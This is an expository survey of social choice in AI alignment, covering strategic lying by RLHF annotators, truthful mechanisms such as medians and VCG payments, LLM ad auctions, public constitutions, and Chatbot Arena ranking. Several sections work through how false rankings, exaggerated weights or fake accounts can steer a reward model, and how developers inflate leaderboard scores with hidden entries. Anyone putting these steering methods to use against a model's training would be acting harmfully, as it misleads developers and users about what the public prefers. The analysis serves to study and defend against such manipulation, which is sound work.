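| Flat pay | Nothing extra | None | Click without reading |
| Golden questions | Undisputed answers | None if the answers really are undisputed | Recognise the tests |
| Repeated questions | Extra labels from each person | None | Follow a fixed cue |
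| Agreement beyond chance | Overlapping sets of questions | Penalises them | Share a cue or an AI model |
| Three linked comparisons | Extra pairs and similar tastes | Can penalise them | Share a cue or an AI model |

For factual questions, test items with known answers ("golden questions") are a sensible start because annotators can understand them and their pay doesn't depend on how colleagues behave. If good test answers are scarce, the developer can add a bonus for agreement beyond chance, adjusted for response length and AI-generated labels.

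For questions of taste, a safer approach is to pay a flat rate that covers the time needed to read both responses and to use only undisputed pairs as golden questions. Repeating questions can then help identify annotators to retrain or interview, but dropping everyone who changes an answer would also remove people with no settled preference.

Before offering a bonus, the developer can calculate what past annotators would have earned under it. If one group of trusted annotators would consistently have earned less than another, the bonus may be penalising that group's tastes. The developer can then run a small trial, randomly assigning new annotators to flat pay or the bonus and comparing their accuracy on hidden tests that don't affect pay.

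## Handling people who want to steer the model

Bonuses for careful work are designed for annotators who care only about pay and effort. An annotator who cares how the model answers questions about rent control may give up a bonus to influence those answers, and false labels sometimes have more influence than honest ones.

### How a false ranking changes the winner

When all five annotators rank honestly, the balanced answer (A) has a Borda count of 7, the one-sided answer (B) 6 and the refusal (C) 2. Two of B's three supporters can make B win by falsely ranking A last, which lowers A's count to 5. If a developer fits free scores, starts from equal odds and trains with λ = 0.1, the honest labels make A about 21 times as likely as B, while the false ones make B about 15 times as likely as A.

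The liars only have to reject A whenever it appears, and they don't need to see anyone else's labels. But lying can backfire. Suppose B's third supporter also lies, and the two who prefer A respond by ranking the refusal first because they prefer it to B. The refusal then wins with 7, against 6 for B and 2 for A, although it is nobody's true first choice.

In a large population with the same mix of preferences, if all three responses appear equally often in the comparisons, more than a fifth of annotators have to lie to put B ahead. If refusals make up only 22% of the sampled responses, A leads by less when everyone is honest, and about 5% of annotators lying is enough. So the way responses are sampled also affects how many people it takes to steer the model.

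### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Majority labels would remove the incentive to lie in this example. B wins when everyone is honest, and the two annotators who prefer A already vote against B in every comparison, so lying can't help them. But lying can help under other sets of preferences, so majority labels are not strategyproof. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved independently, only a dictatorship is strategyproof if the rule uses no chance, annotators may submit any ranking and at least three responses can win.

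The theorem applies to reward learning with strong optimization, which in effect picks the highest-scoring response. It doesn't establish how often an annotator could gain by lying or whether anyone would discover how. There are four ways to avoid its conclusion: restrict the choice to two responses, use chance, restrict the preferences people can have, or charge money. Using chance is of limited help. Gibbard proved in 1977 that with three or more responses, the only strategyproof random rules that always choose a response everyone ranks first are those that pick an annotator by lottery and follow that person's preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such a lottery can deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable welfare, because it gives no extra weight to a small group's strong preference when most people mildly prefer the opposite.

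Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof under certain conditions, which seems to contradict the example above. Their system chooses between two options that someone presents to it, and it meets the same mix of pairs in use as in training. Annotators' utilities are weighted sums of features, and annotators never slip. Under these conditions, the false rankings hurt the people who submit them:

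| Choice the system makes | Honest labels | Two people lie |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 42% | 57% |
| A over C | 82% | 57% |
| B over C | 78% | 63% |

Someone who ranks B, A, C gains from the first change but loses more from the other two. This may protect a system that decides which of two patients receives a kidney, but not a chatbot, which generates its own responses. After strong optimization, the chatbot almost never refuses with either set of labels, so people lose almost nothing by lying.

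### How much damage one annotator can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models k annotators who each label a fixed set of n pairs of responses. Each annotator values responses by a weighted sum of known features and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. A dishonest annotator invents weights and labels every pair as if they were real preferences. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward, while each annotator wants the policy that is best by their own weights.

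In one of their examples, responses have two features, say warmth and brevity. The first response has half a unit of each, and the second has three-quarters of a unit of warmth and no brevity. One annotator values only warmth and the other only brevity, so the first response has a total value of 1 and the second 0.75. If the annotator who values warmth also claims to dislike brevity as much as they like warmth, the first response's total falls to 0.5 and the second response wins with 0.75. The liar's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie can work against MaxMin-RLHF, the method that trains for the worst-off group.

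The damage can be much larger. Suppose ten annotators each value a good response at just under 0.1 and a bad one at 0. An eleventh values the bad response at 0.01 and the good one at 0. This person can raise the bad response's reported value to 1 by claiming to love a feature that it has in abundance but that nobody really cares about. The bad response then wins narrowly, and total value falls from about 1 to 0.01.

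This attack works because the honest annotators care little and the limit on weights lets one person claim to care ten times as much as each of them. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same length would stop it, but the weights would no longer reflect how much each person cares.

Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method will in some cases deliver no more than about 1/k of the best achievable welfare. The proof turns an election into a reward-learning problem in which each person values their favourite response at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost nothing. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that doesn't use randomness must either always follow one annotator, the dictator, or choose between only two responses. If everyone else's favourite is the dictator's second choice, following the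 dictator gives a total welfare of about 1, when nearly k was possible.

Random methods do no better when everyone has a different favourite but the same second choice. These are worst cases, but more data can't remove the limit, because the proof holds even if the developer knows every report exactly.

### Taking the median

The limit disappears if preferences have enough structure. Suppose five people each have an ideal length for a response, on some scale, and like a response less the further it is from their ideal. Their ideals are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, so both the mean and the median are 0.5. If the last person reports 1.9 instead of 0.9, the mean moves to 0.7, much closer to what that person wants. The median stays at 0.5, as it would for any other report above 0.5, and a report below 0.5 can only move it further from that person's ideal. Capping the scale limits how far one person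 can move the mean. If nobody can report more than 1, the same person can raise it only to 0.52.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to rewards with many features:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry reward for each annotator, which gives one set of weights per person.
2. Draw a region around each set that probably contains the weights behind that person's labels.
3. Pick one point from each region and take the median weight for each feature. Consider every median that different picks could produce.
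4. Score each policy by its lowest reward under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The last step makes the method "pessimistic", like Zhong and colleagues' method for Nash welfare. The method also relies on the strong assumption that the policy can adjust each feature independently of the others. If the weights are known exactly, it then raises a feature as far as possible when the median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible when the median weight is negative. People are in effect voting on whether each feature should increase or decrease, so they gain nothing by exaggerating their preferences.

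Real features often trade off against each other, and an annotator can then gain by exaggerating. In the warmth example, suppose three annotators have weights of (0.4, 0.1), (0.5, 0.3) and (1, 0.9) on warmth and brevity. The median weights, (0.5, 0.3), favour the first response, as do the second and third annotators. The first annotator prefers the warmer response and can get it by claiming a weight of 2 on warmth, which moves the median to (1, 0.3) even though the other two report honestly.

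When the assumption holds, an annotator's possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per person, so quadrupling n halves the gain. The gain also depends on how well that person's pairs cover the features of every policy the developer could choose. The bound on lost welfare is roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), where d is the number of features and k is the number of annotators. The second term grows with k, so going from 5 to 50 annotators would require 100 times as many labels from each person to keep it constant.

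The first term is supposed to vanish as the number of annotators grows, but it does so only if the population's median matches its average. In the earlier Pell Grant example, a fifth of students gain 1 from an answer that mentions the grant and the rest lose 0.1. The average is a gain of 0.12, while the median is a loss of 0.1 however many students take part. The paper's proof doesn't account for skewed populations like this one, so its claim that the method converges to the best policy is too broad. No experiments show how much this matters in practice.

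### Charging for influence

Payments are another way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, each participant reports how much money each outcome is worth to them, the developer picks the outcome with the highest total, and each participant pays for the loss their presence causes the others.

Suppose one party values version X of a model at 10, and two others value version Y at 6 and 3. X wins by 10 to 9. Without the first party, the others would have had Y, worth 9 to them, so the first party pays 9 and gains 1. The other two pay nothing. If the first party claimed that X was worth 20, the outcome and the payment would be the same. If it claimed 8, Y would win and it would lose that gain. If X were worth only 8 to the first party, winning by lying would mean paying 9 for it.

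Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply the rule to groups that share one fine-tuned model, such as hospitals or departments of a company. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The provider maximises the members' total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without payments, they prove, a group can gain by lying if its rewards are all positive and not all equal. It can, for instance, understate how much it likes its least favourite response. Each group therefore pays

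(the best the others could do without the group) − (what the others get from the chosen model)

and both terms include the penalty. For example, suppose the two annotators who prefer A form one group and the three who prefer B form another, and everyone values their favourite at 1 and the alternative at 0. With equal starting odds and λ = 1, the model gives B 73% of the time. The larger group gets a total value of 2.19 and pays 1.01. If it claims to have six members, B rises to 98% and the group's value to 2.95, but its payment rises to 2.00. The extra 0.75 of value costs 0.99.

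For the usual KL penalty, Sun and colleagues prove that any other payments that keep honesty optimal differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. Annotators expect to be paid rather than to pay, so a developer could give each of them a flat fee, which doesn't depend on what they report, and subtract the charge. The method doesn't extend to Nash welfare or to maximizing the minimum, because neither objective is a sum over groups.

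Errors in the reward models weaken the guarantee in proportion to their size. If no reward is off by more than 0.05, a group can gain at most 0.10 per member by lying. Computation is a bigger problem, since calculating each group's payment requires another training run without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two alternatives. Using checkpoints saved during the main run requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee. Stopping the extra runs early keeps honesty optimal but can make some payments negative.

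They tested the payments on Llama-2 7B with two simulated groups. In one task, one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humour. In the other task, the groups cared about the quality and the faithfulness of summaries. A group could overstate its size or exaggerate its difference from the other group. Both lies increased the value it got from the model, but in every reported case the payments made honesty the better choice. The success of the payments mostly confirms the mathematics, because the researchers chose the best model from a small fixed set, where the guarantee holds. The gains from lying are more informative, since they show that even crude lies can change a real language model. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Chanwoo Park and colleagues as another attempt to use such payments in RLHF, but consider payments impractical in many real applications.

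### Auctions over a model's answers

Payments are more natural in advertising, where companies already bid for attention. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes an auction for each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. Every advertiser supplies a language model and a bid, and the auction mixes the models' predictions in proportion to the bids.

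Suppose one advertiser's model gives a token a probability of 80% and a rival's gives it 20%. If the first advertiser bids 3 and the rival bids 1, the token has a 65% chance of appearing. To set the price, the auctioneer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs the token if its chance is at least that number. If the number is 0.5, a bid of 1 would have been just enough for the token to appear, so the first advertiser pays 1. If the number is 0.1, the token would have appeared even with a bid of zero, so the first advertiser pays nothing.

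A higher bid always moves the mixture closer to the bidder's preferred distribution, and the expected payment rises only when the mixture improves for the bidder. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities doesn't have this property. If two models both give a token 50% but assign different probabilities to the alternatives, the log average can give it 56%, so a higher bid can push the token's probability away from the 50% the bidder wants. The easy way to merge separately trained policies, by multiplying powers of their probabilities, has the same form and therefore the same drawback.

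In a demonstration with a fictional airline and a fictional resort, the text shifted smoothly from one advertiser to the other as their bids changed, with joint advertisements in between. But the auction relies on the auctioneer knowing each advertiser's true model. An advertiser could submit a more extreme model instead, as in the examples of exaggerated weights.

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, raise this objection and two others. An advertiser may pay for most of a sentence and then lose the token that contains its name, and longer answers cost more. Their own mechanism, MOSAIC, auctions whole replies:

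1. A language model writes several candidate replies, using short factual descriptions of the advertisers so that some candidates mention them.
2. Each advertiser reports how much it values each candidate.
3. The mechanism picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to (π_ref(y)/π_gen(y)) × exp(total reported value/λ), where π_gen is the model that wrote the candidates.

The first factor favours replies that the ordinary model would have given. If four candidate replies are equally likely under both models and an advertiser values one of them at 1, that reply appears 48% of the time at λ = 1 and 71% at λ = 0.5, compared with 25% if nobody bids.

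Ordinary VCG payments guarantee that honesty is optimal only if the auctioneer can find the exact best policy, and finding it over all texts is impossible. MOSAIC instead uses payments based on a 1987 theorem by the economist Jean-Charles Rochet. With these payments, honesty is optimal however few candidates there are, because the probabilities in step 3 are exactly optimal for those candidates. As the number of candidates grows, the result approaches the policy that the best fine-tuning would produce.

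In experiments with a public language model, Soumalias and colleagues report that their method converged quickly with little computation and that advertisers gained on average, though an advertiser can lose on a particular reply. The method accounts for the user's interests only by keeping replies close to those of the ordinary model. This is a weak safeguard, because a reply can differ by one misleading sentence and still be close. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) extends the approach from text to images, with the goal of combining several advertisers in one banner.

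### Wealth, false identities and the threat in practice

VCG measures value by willingness to pay, which depends on wealth. If the first party in the VCG example would pay only 5 for X with the others' income, its wealth alone decides the outcome. That may be acceptable when advertisers buy space, but it is a poor way to decide how a public chatbot discusses rent control. Giving everyone equal credits removes the advantage of wealth but weakens the incentive to be honest. Unless people can save credits for other decisions, unspent ones are worthless, so everyone might as well spend them all.

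False identities break the guarantees more directly. Suppose someone who values Y at 1 faces the party that values X at 10. This person registers two accounts and reports a value of 11 for Y from each. Y wins by 22 to 10, and neither account pays anything, because Y would have won without it. Two fake accounts that copy the person whose ideal is 0.9 can also move the median from 0.5 to 0.6. The proportional rule from Kim and colleagues limits how much probability a group can gain by lying, but that limit rises with the group's apparent size. A developer therefore has to verify participants' identities before relying on any of these methods.

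The papers discussed here show, through proofs or simulations, that annotators can gain by lying about their preferences, but they don't document real cases of annotators doing so to steer commercial models. A paid worker who labels a few hundred pairs among many thousands has little influence and may not know which model the labels will train. An organised group has more influence, especially through channels open to anyone, such as chatbot feedback buttons or public leaderboards that rank models by votes.

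Lies are also hard to recognise in the data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* finds that annotators' inconsistencies lean in one direction, so a lopsided pattern doesn't prove that someone is lying.

A developer can instead measure how vulnerable a pipeline is. The usual measure in auction design is regret, the most that someone could gain by misreporting. To estimate it, the developer takes a sample of contested prompts, changes the labels of 1%, 5% and 20% of annotators so that they always reject one response, and refits the reward model each time. The developer then checks how often the winner changes and whether the people whose labels were changed would prefer the new winner. An and Du warn that a weak search for ways to gain by misreporting can make a mechanism look safer than it is, so the test should include several kinds of misreporting. If 1% of annotators can change many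 winners, it is more urgent to limit how many labels each person contributes and recruit annotators whose identities the developer can check than to adopt a new aggregation rule.

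## Aggregating principles into a constitution

People can tell a developer which rules a model should follow instead of judging particular responses. The developer combines their views into a written constitution and trains the model to apply it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a constitution has an advantage over crowdworkers' labels because the public can read and debate its rules. But a group can accept every rule and still reject what the rules imply.

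### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three raters agree that a model should answer a request if, and only if, the request is lawful and answering it is harmless. They judge one request as follows:

| | Lawful? | Harmless? | Answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but the majority judgments are not. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Conitzer and colleagues cite a 2002 paper by Christian List and Philip Pettit on such logically inconsistent conclusions. List and Pettit proved that no rule for two or more people, judging two propositions and their conjunction, meets all of these conditions:

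- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** swapping two people's judgments changes nothing.
- **Systematicity:** the same pattern of yes and no votes gives the same result for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality:** the group's judgments are complete and consistent, and include whatever follows from them.

The table proves this for three raters. Two raters accept "lawful", two accept "harmless" and two accept "the model should refuse". By anonymity and systematicity, the rule must accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because that means the model should answer a request that is neither lawful nor harmless.

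The usual solutions give up systematicity. The raters can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, in which case the model answers, or vote only on the conclusion, in which case it refuses.

If the premises are matters of fact, voting on them is usually more accurate in large groups than voting on the conclusion. Suppose each rater independently judges each condition correctly 70% of the time. A rater then approves a request that meets both conditions only 49% of the time. With 101 such raters, a vote on the conclusion approves the request about 42% of the time, while votes on the premises almost always approve it. In small groups, voting on the conclusion can be safer. With three raters who judge each condition correctly 80% of the time, the model answers a lawful but harmful request 7% of the time under a vote on the conclusion and 9% under votes on the premises.

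If the raters are expressing what they want, voting on the premises is harder to defend, because the model does something two of the three oppose. It also gives raters a reason to lie, since Rater 2 can get the model to refuse by falsely calling the request unlawful.

People who vote on a constitution's principles are voting on premises from which the model derives conclusions, whereas people who give preference labels vote on the conclusions directly by judging whole responses. People who approve every principle may therefore still dislike how the model behaves.

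### Collective Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares pairs of responses according to written principles, and its choices train the reward model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, let the public supply the principles. The project, by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, went as follows:

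1. **Sample.** The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI.
2. **Statements and votes.** Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. It started with 21 examples from the researchers, and participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, but that is the average per statement.)
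3. **Moderation.** The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training on principles couldn't meet, such as reporting crimes. This left 275 statements.
4. **Selection.** An algorithm sorted participants by their votes into groups of 708 and 386. The researchers ranked statements by the product of the two groups' estimated rates of agreement. They kept the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest product to qualify was 0.723.
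5. **Rewriting.** They merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. **Training.** They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same.

Step 4 selects statements by Nash welfare, with each group weighted equally regardless of size. A statement that everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller group accept scores 0.70 and fails, despite 89% support overall, while one that 86% of each group accept scores 0.74 and passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule, but a statement needed at least 72.3% support in each group. The objection applies better to minorities that the algorithm didn't detect. If 50 people in the larger group reject a statement and everyone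 else accepts it, it still scores 0.93.

Merging similar statements also affects how much weight each idea gets. An idea that appears in several principles influences more comparisons, and "harmless" appears six times in the standard constitution. Merging removed the extra influence of repeated ideas, but it also gave an idea that barely qualified the same weight as one that nearly everyone supported. Huang and colleagues mention that one could instead use each principle in proportion to its score.

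About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The models compared as follows:

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
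| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo points come from human raters' choices between models. A 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons, and Huang and colleagues call it only just statistically significant. (Their results table labels this row "harmfulness", but they discuss it as harmlessness in the text.) The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a particularly large drop for disability. Its answers to political survey questions matched the views of every US ideological group less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it more often declined to give opinions.

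Using public principles therefore did little harm to performance. But nobody measured how closely the model followed its constitution, so the experiment doesn't show that the model does what the public wanted. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated whether models trained this way follow particular principles.

### OpenAI's public input on its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a February update based partly on outside feedback. The company said at the time that it was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

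OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) started with people's judgments of specific responses and worked backwards to principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

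The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of responses, a random ranking would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI also points out that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranking model read the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec's text.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into amendments. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after reading the participants' reasons. Staff then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest, considering safety policy and risks that individual prompts don't reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

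This was a consultation rather than a vote, and no aggregation rule bound the company to the result. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in such feedback mechanisms, but investing in them does not commit it to following what the public says.

### Writing statements that represent everyone

Both companies started with a limited set of statements or responses, which may not include the ones people would like best. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to search a much larger set. Their method relies on two kinds of query:

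- A **discriminative query** predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement.
- A **generative query** takes a group of people and a number r, and writes the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible.

Suppose 100 people need a slate of five statements. The algorithm queries for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is greatest, adds it to the slate, and sets aside the 20 people who rate it highest. It repeats this with the remaining people until the slate is full.

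If the queries are perfect, the slate satisfies *balanced* justified representation, a stronger version of the earlier condition. Each statement represents 20 people, and no group of 20 can name a statement that they all rate at some level or higher while all rating their own assigned statements below that level. To see why, consider any 20 people who all rate some statement at a given level or higher, and the first of them the algorithm set aside. All 20 were still present then, so the query could have returned their shared statement. The statement it did return must therefore have had a 20th-highest rating at or above that level, so this person was assigned a statement they rate at that level or higher.

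The guarantee applies to every possible statement, not only those that someone submitted. It depends on how many people each query can cover. If each query could cover only 16 of the 100 people, no algorithm could guarantee even ordinary justified representation. For large populations whose opinions have enough structure, querying random samples works with high probability, and the necessary sample size doesn't grow with the population.

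Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion policy. They collected long written answers from 100 US residents and used GPT-4o for the queries. Its predicted ratings were off by 0.93 points on average on a 7-point scale. It was good at writing a statement for a given group but bad at deciding who belonged together, so the researchers used clustering to form the groups. They then asked 100 new people to rate the resulting slate and a baseline slate that GPT-4o had written in one step from the same answers:

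| | Algorithm | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | 84 | 78 |
| Felt less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

In the last row, a group has a shared complaint if its members all rated one statement from the other slate at or above a given level and their own assigned statements below it. A group of 20 would violate the guarantee, but the test found none that large in either slate. The algorithm did slightly better on every measure. The high ratings describe the best possible assignment, because the researchers matched people to statements after seeing their ratings, in the way that maximised the average.

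*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) limits the slate's total length in words instead of the number of statements. If 90% of people hold one view, statements expressing it get 90% of the space. The paper also proves that the guarantee weakens gradually when a language model makes mistakes. For example, suppose predicted ratings can be off by one level and generated statements get only 80% as many supporters as the best possible ones. A group then has a valid complaint only if it is at least 25% larger than it would need to be without these errors and its members are missing out by more than two rating levels.

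The PROSE system wrote slates from drug reviews and from comments on improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Its average satisfaction scores ranged from 3.39 to 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.54 to 3.28 for four simpler methods. However, GPT-4o both wrote and scored the slates. On the reviews of an obesity drug, a prompt that included nothing from the reviewers scored 3.15 against PROSE's 3.39, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

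A slate can show which views a constitution has to accommodate, but it can't serve as the constitution itself because its statements may contradict each other.

### Choosing one text for everyone

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, looks for a single statement that a group can endorse. It predicts how each participant would rank its drafts and uses Markus Schulze's voting rule to combine the rankings. Tessler and colleagues report that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

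Schulze's rule compares two statements by chains of majorities, where a chain is as strong as its weakest majority. In the earlier cycle, 70% preferred a to b, 75% preferred b to c and 55% preferred c to a. The chain from a through b to c has a strength of 70%, which is more than the 55% majority for c over a, so a ranks above c and wins overall.

The rule always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. For the five annotators, that is the one-sided answer (B), which two of them rank last. This is odd for a system meant to find common ground, although the problem is smaller if every draft is already a compromise. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, instead search for the statement that leaves the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. They report better worst-case agreement than the Habermas Machine achieves.

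In the early 1980s, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed another approach, which gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) extends it from a fixed list of options to a probability distribution over possible statements. A group containing a share s of the people blocks a statement if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − s of the alternatives to that statement. The statements that nobody blocks form the proportional veto core. As *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) explains, Moulin showed that this core is never empty.

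Two of the five annotators, or 40% of the group, rank B last. They prefer two-thirds of the responses to B, which is more than the 60% they need to block it. The other three block the refusal (C) in the same way, which leaves only the balanced answer (A).

The result depends on the pool of alternatives. If more than 40% of the pool were statements like B, the two could no longer block B, and the three could block A. So whoever chooses the language model and prompt that generate the pool affects the outcome, just as the sampling of responses affects the Borda winner.

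### Deciding what to allow

A constitution also sets limits, and several kinds of response may be acceptable. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study rules that decide which options a society should permit, with no fixed number of winners. Each person says which options they find acceptable and also how much they value each one. The paper offers three main rules:

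- **Approval threshold:** permit every option that at least a chosen share of people accept.
- **Disapproval veto core:** use Moulin's veto, but let people help block only options they find unacceptable.
- **Approval-weighted veto core:** make an option harder to block the more people accept it.

Suppose all five annotators accept A, three also accept B, and the other two also accept C. A 50% threshold permits A and B. The disapproval veto core permits only A, because the two annotators who find B unacceptable are enough to block it. They could not block B if they ranked it last but considered it acceptable.

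The threshold is the only rule that treats people and options equally, never penalises an option for gaining approval, and judges each option without regard to the others. This makes it easy to explain, but it doesn't distinguish scattered mild objections from one group's shared strong objection. The veto core does, but whether it accepts an option depends on which other options are on the list. The veto core also rewards exaggeration, because people gain power to block options by calling more of them unacceptable.

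In experiments on five datasets, including elections and ethical evaluations of AI, rules that failed a principle in theory also failed it in practice. These results don't show where a developer should set the threshold.

### Vague wording, conflicts and samples

Rules that select for broad agreement favour statements that are hard to disagree with. Huang and colleagues scored each statement from 0, if everyone voted the same way, to 1, if votes split evenly. The median score was 0.25, which they take as a sign that participants largely agreed about how chatbots should behave. Some of that agreement may be only about words. All five annotators could approve of a "respectful" model and still disagree about whether a one-sided answer on rent control is respectful.

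To test a principle for vagueness, a developer can ask its supporters to apply it to the same pairs of responses. If the supporters split as evenly as before, the principle hasn't resolved their disagreement. Fish and colleagues avoid some vagueness by having each statement express a whole viewpoint, because they found that statements about separate aspects would tend to be vague and inoffensive.

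Clear principles can also conflict. The public constitution favours responses that are "as unbiased and objective as possible" and ones that give "clear and concise answers". On rent control, the first principle probably favours A and the second might favour B. Huang and colleagues selected each principle separately and left such trade-offs to the model, though they say that choosing them needs much more human input. If the model draws one principle at random for each comparison, the number of principles on each side determines how the labels split. The principles then act as voters, which is how Hollender and Kraiczy treat them in reward training, but participants never voted on how many principles each side should have. A developer could instead ask the public to rank the principles, or to decide difficult cases that show which principle takes priority.

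The samples are also limited, since Huang and colleagues surveyed only Americans who had heard of generative AI, and OpenAI required participants to read English. Even for the intended population, a sample of 1,000 people is less informative than it seems when each person votes on a small share of the statements. If the 38,252 votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements, each statement would have about 139 votes, roughly 49 of them from the smaller group. For a statement that 85% of both groups accept, the product would then have a standard error of about 0.05. The median product was 0.70, close to the cutoff of 0.723, so chance probably decided whether many statements entered the constitution.

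Before adopting a constitution, a developer can resample the participants to see which principles would still be included. It can then show participants how a model following the constitution responds to contested prompts. If they reject a response that follows from principles they approved, the developer can ask them to judge each premise separately to try to find out why. They may interpret a principle differently from the model, or their majority judgments may be inconsistent in the same way as those of the three raters.

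## Ranking AI models by votes and benchmarks

The rules that combine annotators' labels also determine which AI model ranks first. Public arenas collect users' votes between two models' answers, and benchmark suites combine each model's scores on many tests. Developers use these rankings to choose which version of a model to release, and some can train on the prompts that arenas collect.

### How an arena turns votes into ranks

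Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, opened in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site fits a Bradley–Terry score to each model, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Gölz and colleagues point out that this method is in effect Borda's rule, so a model's rank can depend on which models it was compared with.

Suppose model A always gives the balanced answer, model B the one-sided answer and model C the refusal, and voters have the same mix of preferences as the five annotators. With 1,000 votes on each pair, A ranks first. If the site then retires C, all new votes compare A with B, and B overtakes A after about 1,000 of them. Three near-identical entries from B's developer would also put B ahead, as with near-copies of a response.

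Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million votes and found that Chatbot Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation, where the kinds of prompts users sent changed over time, retiring one of four models halfway through produced a completely different ranking.

The site also showed some models much more often than others. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of votes, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. Unequal sampling only makes some scores more precise than others if the Bradley–Terry model describes voters correctly, but it can change the order if the model doesn't, as in the example with A, B and C. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. Their data end in April 2025, so the site's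 policies may have changed since.

### Many entries from one developer

Singh and colleagues also found that some developers could test several models privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private entries from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

To see how much a developer could gain by hiding lower scores, researchers entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the site. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap, but a developer who can hide the lower score still benefits from it. If these are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average.

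Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models scored between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and choosing the better version is ordinary product development. The stronger complaint is that only some developers seem to have known they could do this. The paper's simulated gains are harder to use because it reports about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

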